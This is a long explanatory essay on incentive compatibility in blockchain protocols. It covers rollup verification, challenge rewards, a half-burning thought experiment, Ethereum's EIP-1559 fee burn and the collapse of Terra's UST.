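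In practice, rollups have relied partly on goodwill. Li points out that Arbitrum, one of the largest, asked users in its documentation to assume that at least one well-behaved validator was active. According to the documentation of Base, a rollup launched by the exchange Coinbase, anyone with the necessary equipment and a proving service can run a challenger, and Base may run one as well. An operator with a business to protect has a reason to check even without rewards, but users then have to trust the operator.

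### Paying people to check true claims

A designer can escape the dilemma by rewarding checking, for example by having the protocol deliberately post false claims. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, slightly more than one such claim per 1.1 million would make it worthwhile to check every claim. The protocol would have to pay for these, since no ordinary proposer would want to lose a deposit.

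Another way to get validators to check claims is to require them to report their results on randomly chosen claims, which they can identify only by doing the computation. Let P be the probability that a validator has to report, w the payment for a correct report, k the cost of posting it, C the cost of checking and L the deposit that a validator loses for failing to report. Checking is better than idling if P(w − k + L) > C. With a deposit of $100,000 and a checking cost of $1, requiring a report on about one claim in 100,000 is enough.

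That condition alone doesn't give anyone a reason to become a validator. Mamageishvili and Felten set a separate condition for this, that the average payment must cover the cost of checking and whatever the validator could have earned by investing the deposit elsewhere. A bigger deposit makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Li adds that if the money comes from newly created coins, users pay for the checking through inflation.

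Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a test that uses penalties alone. Each claim contains a hash of all the balances in the rollup, computed from two smaller hashes. Occasionally the contract picks a validator at random, who must submit those two hashes within a time limit. A validator who has processed the transactions already has them, and one who doesn't answer loses coins. Lee finds an equilibrium in which every validator checks and proposers are honest, with penalties below $1,000 and tests for fewer than 1 per cent of claims. However, the answer is the same for everyone, so a validator who hasn't processed the transactions could pass by getting the hashes from one who has.

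### Whether the reward reaches an honest challenger

Someone who finds a false claim may still not be paid for it. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, consider N challengers, of whom a minority A secretly work with the proposer. When a challenge succeeds, the protocol pays a share α of the proposer's deposit D to the winning challengers and destroys the rest. They want a design in which honest challengers don't expect to lose money by challenging a false claim, and the proposer and accomplices together lose at least a fraction η of the deposit. Destroying part of the deposit helps with the second goal, because otherwise proposers could challenge their own claims from another account and get everything back.

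Some protocols pay only the first challenger. If the proposer can auction the first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone, since the money goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers then never win, and they lose what they spent on finding the error. If a block producer runs the auction instead, competing challengers bid away almost the whole reward, so even the winner cannot recover the cost of finding the error.

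If the order is random, each of N challengers wins with probability 1/N, so the reward has to cover the cost of everyone's search. Suppose finding the error costs each challenger 10 coins and completing the proof costs the winner another 20. The reward must then be at least 100 × 10 + 20 = 1,020 coins with 100 challengers, and at least 10,020 with 1,000.

Lee and colleagues propose paying an equal share to everyone who submits a valid challenge, so challengers gain nothing by competing over the order of submission. If c is the full cost of a challenge, honest challengers at least break even when αD/N ≥ c. The accomplices recover a fraction A/N of the reward, so the second goal requires 1 − αA/N ≥ η. Both conditions can hold only if D is at least as large as both Nc and Ac/(1 − η).

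Suppose there are 100 challengers, 40 of whom are the proposer's accomplices. Each challenger incurs a cost of 30 coins, and the proposer's side must lose 80 per cent of the deposit. The smallest deposit that works is 6,000 coins, with half going to the challengers. Each challenger then receives 30 coins and breaks even. The accomplices recover 1,200 coins, so the proposer's side loses 4,800, which is the required 80 per cent.

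Lee and colleagues call this design scale-free because Ac/(1 − η) doesn't contain N, though they note that this holds only while accomplices make up a large enough share. In the example, honest challengers can join without raising the deposit until there are 200 challengers in all. After that, each new challenger adds 30 coins to it. By the same formulas, a random draw among 100 challengers would meet both goals with a deposit of only 2,040 coins. Paying everyone therefore requires a larger deposit, and its advantage is protection against whoever controls the order.

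The model also assumes that someone has already made a false claim. It includes the cost of challenging that claim but not the cost of checking all the true claims before it, so the verifier's dilemma remains and a protocol would still need something like random tests.

### Offences without proof and gains larger than the deposit

Deposits can only deter deviations that somebody can prove and attribute to a particular participant. For example, a revoked state carries Alice's signature, and anyone can recompute a rollup's balances. A failure to respond is much harder to punish because, like a late block, it may be caused by a bad connection. A protocol can penalize missed deadlines, as Lee's test does, but it then also punishes honest participants whose connections fail.

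Some thefts can't be penalised because they look like ordinary failures. Lightning users who don't share a channel can pay each other through intermediaries, who each earn a fee. Each participant on the route locks coins for the next one, who can claim them by presenting a secret that the recipient reveals. In what Rain and colleagues call the wormhole attack, the third of three intermediaries passes the secret directly to the first, skipping the second. The second intermediary's locked coins eventually come back as if the payment had failed, while the other two keep all three fees. No message proves that anyone broke a rule. Fulgor, a variant of the protocol, makes this theft impossible by giving each intermediary a different secret.

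A proven offender loses no more than the deposit, since there is usually nobody to sue for any further damage. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a $1 million deposit is enough to deter a $1 billion theft if a successful challenge also cancels the theft and the chance of a challenge is above 99.9 per cent. If the thief could keep the $1 billion even when caught, the deposit would not deter the theft, however likely detection was.

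A deposit that was large enough when a protocol started may be too small once the protocol holds more money. *Calyx* (2025), a proposal for a private rollup, considers an operator who bribes the verifiers to ignore a false claim. The bribes are profitable if they total less than the funds the operator can steal, so the proposal recommends increasing the operator's deposit, or the number of verifiers, as the value in the rollup grows.

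The deposit must also still be locked when proof of the offense arrives. An offender who can withdraw it first loses nothing, so proof-of-stake protocols make validators wait before withdrawing their coins. Budish and colleagues give a mathematical justification for making this delay long. In Lightning, the timelock on Alice's coins serves the same purpose.

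## An incentive-compatible protocol that destroys half of its participants' funds

A deposit deters whatever the contract defines as an offence, whether or not the offence harms anybody. That makes it easy to build a protocol that destroys half of everyone's funds and that rational people still follow "once they choose to participate". Avarikioti and colleagues mention such a protocol but don't spell it out.

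### Building the protocol

Ten participants each lock 100 coins in a smart contract. Before a deadline, each must sign a transaction that sends 50 of their coins to an unspendable address, one that nobody holds the key to. At the deadline, the contract returns the remaining 50 coins to each participant who signed. If a participant hasn't signed, the contract sends all 100 of their coins to the unspendable address.

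Ann, one of the ten, ends up with 50 coins if she signs and none if she refuses. Nothing the other nine do changes either number, so signing is her dominant strategy. It is also strictly better than refusing, so universal signing is the only Nash equilibrium. All ten comply, and 500 of the 1,000 coins vanish. (Burning coins can serve a purpose or raise the value of the rest, but a coin maximiser's payoff counts only coins.)

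Colluding doesn't help the ten participants. A coalition's joint payoff is 50 coins for each member who signs, so every refusal costs it 50, and if all ten refuse they lose everything. This depends on the contract confiscating deposits automatically. If the participants instead had to approve each confiscation by majority vote, all ten could refuse to sign, vote down every confiscation and leave with their 1,000 coins. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes the commitment smart contracts provide as being as strong as the network's cryptographic security. To escape, the ten would have to change the blockchain itself, because no person decides whether the contract confiscates a deposit.

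Recruiting a miner doesn't help either. The miner could try to keep Ben's signature out of the blocks until the deadline, but Ben's 100 coins would then go to the unspendable address, and nobody would profit. Destroying the coins makes the protocol harder to attack, because censoring Ben might be profitable if the contract instead shared forfeited coins among those who had signed.

The designer could also send the 50 coins to their own account instead of the unspendable address. Ann would still choose between 50 and 0, and the designer would collect 500. *Game Manipulators* (2023) analyzes how an outsider can obtain fees from players by offering them binding contracts. It also finds that players who learn by trial and error reach the predicted outcome in some games but not in others. However, learners who try to minimise regret reliably avoid dominated strategies, such as refusing to sign.

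### Enforcement works whatever the action is for

Let c be the cost of some action that leaves proof, and let F be the amount a participant forfeits by not doing it. Refusing saves c but never goes unnoticed, so the condition for deterrence, pD > G, becomes

F > c.

In the half-burning protocol, c is 50 and F is 100, though a forfeit of 51 would have been enough. The condition is the same whether c is the cost of storing somebody's files, sending coins to the designer or sabotaging a competitor. It has no term for who, if anyone, benefits from the action.

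In *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, Schwartzbach (2021) calls enforcement trivial when the mechanism can observe every action, because it can punish anyone who deviates. The designer chooses which behaviour to enforce, and Schwartzbach calls that behaviour "honest" only "for lack of a better term".

The problem is harder when a contract receives unreliable evidence. In Schwartzbach's model, each outcome of the game produces a signal with known probabilities, and the contract pays or fines people according to the signal. If U is the table of original payoffs, Φ the table of signal probabilities and Λ the table of fines, the average payoffs become U − ΛΦ. A designer can produce any desired payoffs exactly when Φ has a left inverse, which means that the signals, on average, reveal how the game ended.

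For example, suppose the ten participants must each smash a machine worth 50 coins, and a jury that is right nine times out of ten reports who did it. The designer wants refusing to cost 100 coins on average and wants the jury's mistakes to cost compliant participants nothing on average. A fine of 112.5 coins for those the jury finds against, and a bonus of 12.5 for those it clears, achieves both:

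- a participant who smashes the machine pays 0.1 × 112.5 − 0.9 × 12.5 = 0 on average;
- a participant who refuses pays 0.9 × 112.5 − 0.1 × 12.5 = 100 on average.

Everyone therefore smashes a working machine. If the jury were right six times out of ten, the fine would have to rise to 300 coins. If it were right half the time, no fine would work, because its verdicts would be unrelated to who complied. So the quality of the evidence, not the value of the action, limits what a designer can enforce.

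Threats are also cheaper for the designer than payments. Paying ten people to burn 50 coins each would take more than 500 coins, while threatening them with a forfeit costs nothing, because the contract never has to carry out the threat if everyone complies.

A designer can even impose losses without prescribing any costly action. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proves that adding any function of the other players' reports to a player's payment leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, because players cannot affect that part of their own payment. Suppose each of ten participants earns 1 coin by complying and loses 5 coins for every other participant who complies. If all ten comply, each loses 44 coins, but anyone who stopped alone would lose 45, so all ten comply. The coalition condition does rule out this protocol, because the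 ten could all stop together and lose nothing.

Some working systems also waste resources, though less severely. Abraham and colleagues mention several systems for backing up or distributing data that are designed so that selfish users have no reason to deviate. These systems make computers send garbage data to balance everyone's use of bandwidth. The waste helps keep the systems stable, which may justify it, but the equilibrium condition alone doesn't settle whether it does.

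### The revelation principle covers bad outcomes too

By the revelation principle, an incentive-compatible mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome. The proof moves people's strategies into the mechanism. Suppose Ann and Ben bid for one place in a block and the winner pays their own bid. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 coins. In equilibrium, each bids half of what the place is worth to them, so if it is worth 8 to Ann and 6 to Ben, Ann wins and pays 4.

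Now suppose a new auction replaces this one. People report their values, and a program halves the reports before running the old auction. Ann reports 8, the program bids 4 for her, and the result is the same. If she could gain by reporting 6, she could have gained in the old auction by bidding 3, but in equilibrium no other bid is better for her. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new auction.

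This makes a designer's search much easier. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, a researcher can consider only mechanisms in which people report their information truthfully, and pick the one that best serves the goal. But the copying also works for outcomes nobody wants. The two mining pools, for example, sabotage each other in equilibrium, though a truce would pay them both more. A mediator's plan would be incentive-compatible in Myerson's sense if it recommended the sabotage, but not if it recommended the truce.

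The principle's general form covers hidden actions as well as private information, so it can also apply to following a protocol. Myerson's mediator works out what each person would have done in the original equilibrium and recommends it. Nobody gains by disobeying, because the recommendation already follows their own best strategy.

The proof assumes a trustworthy mediator who hears everyone in confidence. A blockchain has no such mediator, and the miner who chooses the transactions for a block has interests of their own. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, warn that the principle isn't "automatic" for fee auctions. In the halving example, the miner has to select transactions as if the program had halved the bids. The blockchain's rules must then apply the halving themselves when they confirm and charge for transactions, because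 a strategic miner might not have done it.

Chung and colleagues use this double check to prove the principle for fee auctions in which users simply submit bids, provided the auction resists deviations by single users, by the miner, and by the miner together with up to c users. The result helps show what designers can't do, because a proof that no truthful auction has these properties also rules out the untruthful ones.

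The principle fails for a weaker kind of protection against collusion, which requires only that some bidding rule, not necessarily the one recommended to users, gives the miner and all users together their best joint outcome. For blocks of limited size, Chung and colleagues construct an admittedly contrived auction that has this protection and also resists manipulation by individual users and by the miner, and they prove that no truthful auction can do the same. Their auction uses one bidding rule to satisfy individual users and another to protect against collusion, and a truthful copy can't build in both. Their proof doesn't cover protocols with many rounds, such as mining. The half-burning protocol needs no such theorem, because its equilibrium can be checked by comparing 50 with 0.

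### The decision to join

Ann has 100 coins before she locks them. If she joins, she ends up with 50 by complying or 0 by deviating, so the half-burning protocol satisfies the incentive constraint. But it fails the participation constraint, which requires that joining leave a participant at least as well off as staying out, because Ann would keep all 100 coins if she stayed out.

Myerson's example of a seller and a buyer shows how the two constraints conflict. When only one party is eager to trade, his mechanism gives that party a gain of $20 but lets the trade happen only five times out of six. If the eager party gained $25 instead, honesty would be an equilibrium even if the trade always happened, and no worthwhile trade would fail.

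A seller who values the object at $80 would then have to sell it for $75. Reporting honestly would cost her $2.50 on average, and claiming to value it at $0 would cost her $42.50. Honesty is her best choice if she takes part, but she would do better not to. Lowering the eager trader's gain to $20 removes her loss, but the chance of trade then has to fall to 5/6 to keep eager traders honest.

Some mechanisms work only if people can't refuse to take part. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes one that always chooses the efficient shared project and collects exactly enough to pay for it, but some people would rather not join it once they know their own preferences. Compulsion can benefit a group. The Academy notes that English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French ones, arguably because French villages needed unanimous consent. But nobody can compel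 people to join an open blockchain protocol, so its designer must also satisfy the participation constraint.

A modeller can build the constraint into the definition by adding "stay out" to Ann's strategies. If the prescribed behaviour is to join and sign, she gains 50 coins by staying out, so the half-burning protocol is no longer incentive-compatible. The result therefore depends on whether the game starts before or after she locks her coins. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) starts the game before players pay their deposits. It studies games that players repeat a fixed number of times, deciding in every round whether to pay a deposit. A strategy covers both actions and deposit decisions, and the equilibrium has to hold after every possible history, so no player pays a deposit when refusing would be better for them.

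### How people end up inside

Although the constraint fails so plainly, people could still end up in the protocol by joining before the rules change. Suppose Ann locks 100 coins under rules that entitle her to 105 back, and the people who control the contract's code then replace it with the half-burning version. She could have kept her 100 coins by refusing to join, but refusing to sign now leaves her with nothing because the contract already holds her money. Myerson discusses a similar problem between investors and governments, where investors need credible guarantees that the government won't expropriate them later. On a blockchain, the guarantee could be code that nobody can alter, or a notice period longer than the time it takes to withdraw. Withdrawal delays stop offenders from escaping with their deposits, but they also make it more likely that a rule change will take effect before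 everyone else can leave.

Other participants misunderstand the rules. The code is public, but Ann may have relied on a summary or misread a condition. When she finds out, she will still sign, since 50 coins are better than none. So even if everyone complies, this is no evidence that they knew what they were joining.

It is also possible to join with open eyes and lose. Suppose Ann gains 5 coins if all goes well and loses 50 if the burn happens, and she thinks the burn has probability r. Joining pays on average if

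5(1 − r) > 50r,

which means r must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At 5 per cent, she expects to gain 2.25 coins, so joining is a good bet for a coin maximiser. If ten people take it together, then in one case out of twenty they lose 500 coins between them, and they comply at every step. If the true probability is 20 per cent, each of them loses 6 coins on average by joining. Checking that nobody gains by refusing to sign won't reveal the mistake, because that calculation starts after they have joined.

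### Bad equilibria beside good ones

The half-burning protocol has only one equilibrium, so its outcome is at least predictable. Many protocols have several, and passing the Nash test guarantees only that the prescribed behaviour is one of them. Abraham and colleagues give the example of a network in which sending a message costs a little and everyone benefits if the network functions. If nobody else sends messages, a participant gains nothing by sending one, so silence is also an equilibrium.

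Protocols that pay people to agree with one another are especially prone to useless equilibria. Suppose ten testers each try a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each one's impression is right nine times in ten. The protocol pays a tester 10 coins if their report matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If all report honestly, two reports match 82 per cent of the time, so each tester earns 8.2 coins on average. A tester who lied while the others were honest would earn only 1.8, so honesty is an equilibrium. But everyone saying "good" without trying the product is also an equilibrium. Their reports then always match and each earns 10 coins, although the reports contain no information about the product.

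*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* deals with this by fining a tester whenever all the others give the same report. The fine depends only on other people's reports, so by the result above it changes the payoffs but not the equilibria. With a fine of 5 coins, each tester earns 5 coins if everyone always says "good" and about 6.3 on average if everyone is honest, since nine honest colleagues all agree less than 40 per cent of the time. The testers now have a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium. They could still get stuck in the other one, because a tester who alone says "bad" drops from 5 coins to minus 5.

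In implementation theory, economists try to remove bad equilibria altogether. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates why this matters with the double auction, in which buyer and seller name prices at the same time. This auction has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the most efficient result that incentives allow to one that achieves nothing.

Schwartzbach sees no compelling reason for people to choose the honest equilibrium when a dishonest one is just as good for them, and adds that they may have motives the payoffs leave out, such as spite. The paper therefore measures security by how much a deviator loses. By that measure, the protocol that destroys half of the funds is very secure, because anyone who deviates loses 50 coins.

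### When the outcome is worth having

The half-burning protocol is a good objection to treating incentive compatibility as a sign of quality, but it does little to undermine the property itself. If a designer has shown that a protocol produces a good outcome when everybody complies, incentive compatibility gives a reason to expect that they will. Without it, the good outcome depends on participants' goodwill. The same reasoning holds for the half-burning protocol, where it correctly predicts that participants will comply and 500 coins will be destroyed.

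Deposits and confiscation can also make people better off. Schwartzbach considers a seller who mails an item to a stranger on the internet. Suppose the item is worth 50 coins to the seller and 150 to the buyer, and the price is 100. Once the buyer has the item, refusing to pay is more profitable, so the seller never sends it and each misses out on a gain of 50.

Now suppose the buyer and seller each also put 100 coins into a contract that uses the deposits only if the buyer disputes the delivery. An arbiter who is right nine times in ten settles any dispute. By Schwartzbach's formula, anyone who deviates loses at least 80 coins on average. The seller sends the item, the buyer pays, and each is 50 coins better off than if they had stayed out. Unlike the half-burning protocol, this contract gives the traders a reason to join as well as a reason to comply.

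A bad equilibrium can even help to secure a good outcome. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players follow a plan in which they commit to paying one another, adding commitments each round until the outcome they want becomes a Nash equilibrium. After every round, the game has a "punishment equilibrium" that leaves each player worse off than the plan would. If anyone deviates, the others stop making commitments and play that equilibrium. A cap on each round's payments prevents the defector from paying to escape the punishment.

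## When a protocol destroys coins on purpose

Ethereum destroys part of the fee on every transaction. This protects the price it charges for space in its blocks, which users and block producers could otherwise evade by private agreement. Counting only the coins left would ignore this purpose and make Ethereum look like a mild version of the half-burning protocol.

### An auction run by an interested party

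Users bid for limited space in a block, and the block's producer, a miner or validator, picks the winners and has a stake in the result. Producers can add fake transactions that look exactly like real ones, and they can deal privately with any user. The protocol only controls the fees it charges afterward, based on the block's contents.

In a second-price auction, a block producer can profit by adding a fake bid. Suppose a block has room for three transactions and the highest bids are 10, 8 and 3 coins. Losing bids never reach the blockchain, so the protocol charges all three winners the lowest winning bid instead of the highest losing one. An honest producer collects 3 × 3 = 9 coins. If the producer replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8, the two real winners pay 8 each and the producer collects 16. The fake bid costs the producer nothing because its fee goes back to the producer.

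The example comes from Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, which sets three requirements for a fee rule:

1. Every user has a dominant strategy, as long as the producer follows the rules.
2. A producer who cares only about income from the current block does best by choosing transactions as the rule prescribes and adding no fakes.
3. No private deal between the producer and a group of users can make all of them better off than open bidding would.

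Users' payoffs here include the value of getting into the block as well as the coins they pay. Suppose a user values inclusion at v coins per unit of transaction size and pays a fee per unit, of which the producer receives p and the protocol burns q. For a transaction of size s, the user's payoff is (v − p − q) · s.

When the producer and users collude, p stays within the group and cancels out, but q leaves it. If including a transaction costs the producer μ per unit of size, the group's joint payoff is the sum of

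(v − q − μ) · s

over the transactions in the block. Roughgarden proves that a rule meets the third requirement exactly when open bidding can always achieve the highest possible joint payoff.

Bitcoin uses a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid and the block producer keeps everything. It meets the second and third requirements but fails the first. A user who values a place in the block at 10 coins should bid just over 3 if the best competing bid is 3, and just over 8 if it is 8, so users have to guess what others will bid.

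### Ethereum's fee rule, step by step

Ethereum also used a first-price auction until August 2021, when it adopted EIP-1559, a proposal by its co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Users pay for gas, a measure of how much work a transaction causes, which is priced in gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit. A simple payment uses 21,000 units.

1. The protocol computes a base fee from the previous blocks. Every transaction must pay it, and nothing in the current block can change it.
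2. Each block has a target size and can grow to twice that size. A full block raises the next base fee by 12.5 per cent, an empty one lowers it by 12.5 per cent, and a block exactly on target leaves it unchanged.
3. Each user names a tip and a cap. They pay the base fee plus the tip, or the cap if that is lower.
4. The protocol burns the base fee and gives the rest to the producer.

If the base fee is 100 gwei per unit of gas, a user who offers a tip of 4 gwei and sets a cap of 200 pays 104 gwei per unit. The protocol burns 100 of that and the producer gets 4. A simple payment uses 21,000 units of gas, so the user pays 0.002184 ether in total.

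The base fee acts as a posted price. Users can set the cap to what the transaction is worth to them and the tip to the producer's small cost of including it. If the block has room for everyone willing to pay the price, and nobody bids more than their transaction is worth, no other bid would leave a user better off.

### What a side deal would be worth

Suppose the protocol paid the base fee to the producer instead of burning it. The base fee is 100 gwei per unit of gas, the block is half full, and Ben has a transaction worth 60 gwei per unit to him. If everyone follows the protocol, Ben doesn't submit it. But he could bid 100 gwei on the blockchain if the producer privately agreed to refund 70. The table gives their payoffs in gwei per unit of gas, ignoring the producer's costs.

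| | Ben | Producer | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal, producer receives the base fee | +30 | +30 | +60 |
| Same deal, protocol burns the base fee | +30 | −70 | −40 |

Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei per unit of gas and Ben's transaction is worth 60 to him. If the producer receives the base fee, it can refund Ben 70. Ben then pays 30 for something worth 60, and the producer earns 30 from space that would have stayed empty. On a simple payment, which uses 21,000 gas, each gains 0.00063 ether. If the protocol burns the base fee, no refund can leave both better off, because together they destroy 100 to obtain something worth 60.

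If producers received the base fee, other users would make similar deals and the blocks would fill up. The official base fee would then rise by 12.5 per cent per block, reaching more than ten times its starting level after 20 blocks. This wouldn't deter anyone, because refunds would rise with it. Roughgarden's earlier report, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), shows that the system would turn back into a first-price auction, with users negotiating fees in private.

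Burning the base fee also makes fake transactions expensive. Suppose the target is 12.5 million units of gas per block, and users would buy 20 million units at a price of zero and 100,000 fewer for every gwei added to the price. At 75 gwei they buy exactly the target amount and pay 0.9375 ether. At 100 gwei they buy only 10 million units but pay 1 ether. If producers received the base fee, they could push it up to 100 gwei and keep it there by adding 2.5 million units of fake transactions to every block, at almost no cost to themselves. With burning, the fake transactions would cost them 0.25 ether per block, and they would receive none of the higher base fee.

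Burning doesn't prevent side deals if the amount burned depends on the bids. Suppose a protocol runs a first-price auction and burns half of each payment. A user who bids 10 coins pays 10, and the producer receives 5. If the user instead bids zero and privately pays the producer 7.5, the user saves 2.5, the producer earns 2.5 more and the protocol burns nothing. Ethereum's rule avoids this because earlier blocks have already fixed the base fee.

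Producers could still collude over many blocks, for example by publishing empty ones to drive the base fee to zero. Roughgarden considers such collusion fragile because each producer would have to give up tips they could collect immediately. Unlike the single-block results, this is an argument about likely behaviour, not a theorem.

The scheme works as long as the protocol withholds the coins from the producer who chooses the transactions, so it doesn't have to destroy them. For example, it could divide each block's base fees among the producers of the next 1,000 blocks without changing the single-block guarantees. The choice mostly depends on who should benefit. Burning the fees favours everyone who holds ether, while paying them to later producers favours producers and makes their income less predictable.

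Glassnode, a company that tracks blockchain data, counts about 4.63 million ether burned since the upgrade. Daodu (2026), in *Tom Lee Says Ethereum Is as Scarce as Bitcoin*, reports that in November 2026 the protocol was burning about 3,600 ether a month and creating about 92,000, so burning offset only about 4 per cent of the new coins.

Burning rules out deals like Ben's at any base fee, so the low rate isn't a failure of the incentive scheme. *Vitalik Buterin says ETH should be valued as a store of value* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Buterin defended the burn that month as "fine and good", but said that ether's value comes from elsewhere and that holders shouldn't mind if burning never offsets even a tenth of new issuance. Burning for other reasons is more contentious. A proposal to burn a growing share of validators' rewards as more ether is locked up was withdrawn in October 2026 after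 pushback.

### No fee rule does everything

Ethereum's rule fails the first requirement when demand jumps. If more users are willing to pay the base fee than even a double-sized block can hold, they compete through tips, and the auction becomes first-price again until the base fee catches up.

Roughgarden considers a "tipless" variant in which the code fixes the tip, so users don't have to guess how much to offer. But suppose the base fee is 100 gwei per unit of gas, the fixed tip is 1, and Ann and Ben both want the last place in a block, which is worth 150 to her and 130 to him. Both would pay the same price, so the place may go to Ben. Ann can then offer the producer 10 gwei per unit to include her instead, and still come out 39 ahead. The tipless rule keeps bidding simple during a spike in demand but allows side deals.

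Roughgarden's comparison of six fee rules shows similar trade-offs:

| Fee rule | Users have a clear best bid | Producer gains nothing by cheating | No profitable side deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | no | yes | yes |
| Second-price auction | almost | no | almost |
| First-price auction, part burned | no | yes | no |
| EIP-1559 | usually | yes | yes |
| EIP-1559, part of base fee paid to producer | usually | yes | no |
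| Tipless | yes | yes | usually |

Chung and Shi (2021) prove in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that no rule can score "yes" in every column under their stricter test for collusion, which requires that a producer and users cannot raise their joint payoff above what they get from honest behaviour. If blocks have a limited size, the only rule that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy for users and also resists collusion between a producer and a single user is one that never confirms any transaction, and this holds even for rules that choose the winners at random.

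"Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design" also questions an assumption behind its impossibility result, that a fake or inflated bid costs nothing if it doesn't get into the current block. In practice, nobody can withdraw a transaction after announcing it, so a later producer may include it and collect the fee. If a transaction is worth 5 coins to Ann and she bids 8 to manipulate the price, she risks losing up to 3 coins. If cheaters are assumed to lose any fixed fraction of that worst-case amount, however small, a rule called the burning second-price auction meets all three requirements. Most versions of it confirm only a random selection of the eligible bids, leaving some block space unused in exchange for protection against collusion.

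*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) reports that no rule without randomness meets all three requirements, even under Roughgarden's weaker test for collusion. Some randomised rules may still meet them if colluders can't see the random draw in advance, but these rules would fall well short of giving block space to those who value it most.

Roughgarden's third requirement covers side deals that benefit everyone who joins them, but it doesn't cover threats by a block producer. Suppose three users value a place in the block at 150, 130 and 110 gwei, and the base fee is 100. The producer announces that it will include only users who privately pay it 30 on top of the base fee. Two users pay, the third drops out, and the producer earns 60 instead of almost nothing. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) proves that Ethereum's rule is vulnerable to such threats,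 although it does resist collusion. The proof concerns a single block, and a user who can wait may find a less demanding producer in the next one. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) describes rules that resist these threats without heavy use of cryptography, and proves limits on what these rules can achieve.

Zhang and colleagues add their requirement that nobody can harm honest participants without also harming themselves. When a single producer builds the block, a rule can have any three of these four properties, but not all four: it meets this requirement even if the producer colludes with a user, it gives the producer some income, it rewards honest bidding, and it gives the producer no reason to cheat. A rule can have all four if a committee of at least three producers runs the auction jointly, using cryptography that stops a minority from excluding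 bids, and picks some winners at random.

### Who bears the loss

If the total value of all coins stays the same, destroying some makes each remaining coin worth more. Roughgarden compares burning to a company buying back its shares, which benefits every remaining shareholder in proportion to their holding. Whether a particular holder gains or loses depends on how the fraction of their coins destroyed compares with the fraction destroyed for everyone else.

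Suppose there are 1,000,000 coins, together worth $1,000,000. If every holder lost half of their coins, each remaining coin would be worth $2. Everyone would own the same share as before and be just as rich.

Now suppose only the ten participants in the half-burning protocol lose coins. They hold 1,000 coins between them and burn 500, which leaves 999,500 in existence, each worth slightly over $1.0005. The participants' remaining 500 coins are worth $500.25, so they have lost $499.75. That value goes to the other holders, who gain about 5 cents for every 100 coins they own.

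In general, if the participants own a fraction f of all coins and burn half of them, they lose (1 − f)/(2 − f) of their wealth. This is almost half if f is tiny, a third if they own half of all coins, and nothing if they own all of them. The number of coins each participant loses does not depend on f.

These figures assume that total value doesn't change, but in practice it changes all the time. Daodu cites estimates that the supply of ether is growing by 0.90 per cent a year and the supply of bitcoin by 0.82 per cent. Yet by late November 2026 the price of ether had fallen 42.4 per cent since the start of the year, and the price of bitcoin 30.3 per cent. If total value were constant, a month's burning would raise the price of ether by only about 0.003 per cent.

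Ethereum's burn also differs from the half-burning protocol in what users get for their coins. Someone who pays 104 gwei for a place worth 150 to them is 46 better off, even though the protocol destroys 100 of the 104. They would probably have paid about as much without the burn, since Roughgarden argues that no fee rule is likely to reduce average fees much while so many people compete for so little space. The burn mainly hurts the producers, who would otherwise have received the money. Their lower income can weaken the network's security by attracting less computing power or fewer locked coins, so newly created coins have to make up the difference.

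Suppose one group burns 500 coins in the half-burning protocol and another burns 500 coins in fees for block space worth 700 coins to them. Counting only coins gives the same loss for both groups, because it leaves out the value of the block space.

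## Real systems in which participants followed the incentives and lost money

The half-burning protocol is a thought experiment, but people have also lost money in real systems after doing what the rules rewarded. Holders of Terra's UST and Olympus's OHM coins lost money because a choice that looked profitable for one person had a very different result when many people were deciding at once. Ethereum validators have lost coins because penalties designed for cheats have hit people who were trying to comply.

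### Terra: a dollar's worth of a falling coin

Terra was a blockchain with two main coins. LUNA's price floated freely, and UST was a stablecoin, designed to stay at one dollar. Other large stablecoins are backed by government bonds or similar assets, but Terra relied on a smart contract that exchanged one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, or a dollar's worth of LUNA for one new UST, and destroyed the coins it took in. An oracle, a service that feeds outside prices into a blockchain, updated the LUNA price every 30 seconds. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) uses Terra's transaction records to reconstruct its collapse in May 2022.

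The rule made it profitable to keep UST at a dollar. If UST traded at 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep 2 cents, minus fees. Each trade destroyed one UST, which reduced the supply and pushed the price back up.

The trade only works if somebody buys the LUNA. If there are 1 billion LUNA worth $10 each, swapping 1 billion UST creates 100 million more, increasing the supply by a tenth. If the price has fallen to $1, the same swap doubles the supply, and at 10 cents it multiplies the supply by eleven. The contract issues a fixed dollar value of LUNA for each UST, so it creates more coins as the price falls, and selling those coins can push the price down further.

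The price doesn't have to fall this way. Liu and colleagues point out that traders who already treat every UST as a claim on LUNA will have allowed for the extra coins, so they learn nothing new from a swap. But discussions on social media suggest that many holders valued LUNA with little regard for how many UST existed.

Most of the demand for UST came from Anchor, a lending program on Terra that paid depositors about 19.5 per cent a year, while the main lending programs on Ethereum paid 2 to 3 per cent on stablecoins. Joining looked much better than staying out, so the participation constraint seemed easy to meet. Borrowers' payments didn't cover the interest, so Terra's developer, Terraform Labs, subsidised it, and by April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. Just before the crash there were 18.5 billion UST, about 12 billion of them in Anchor.

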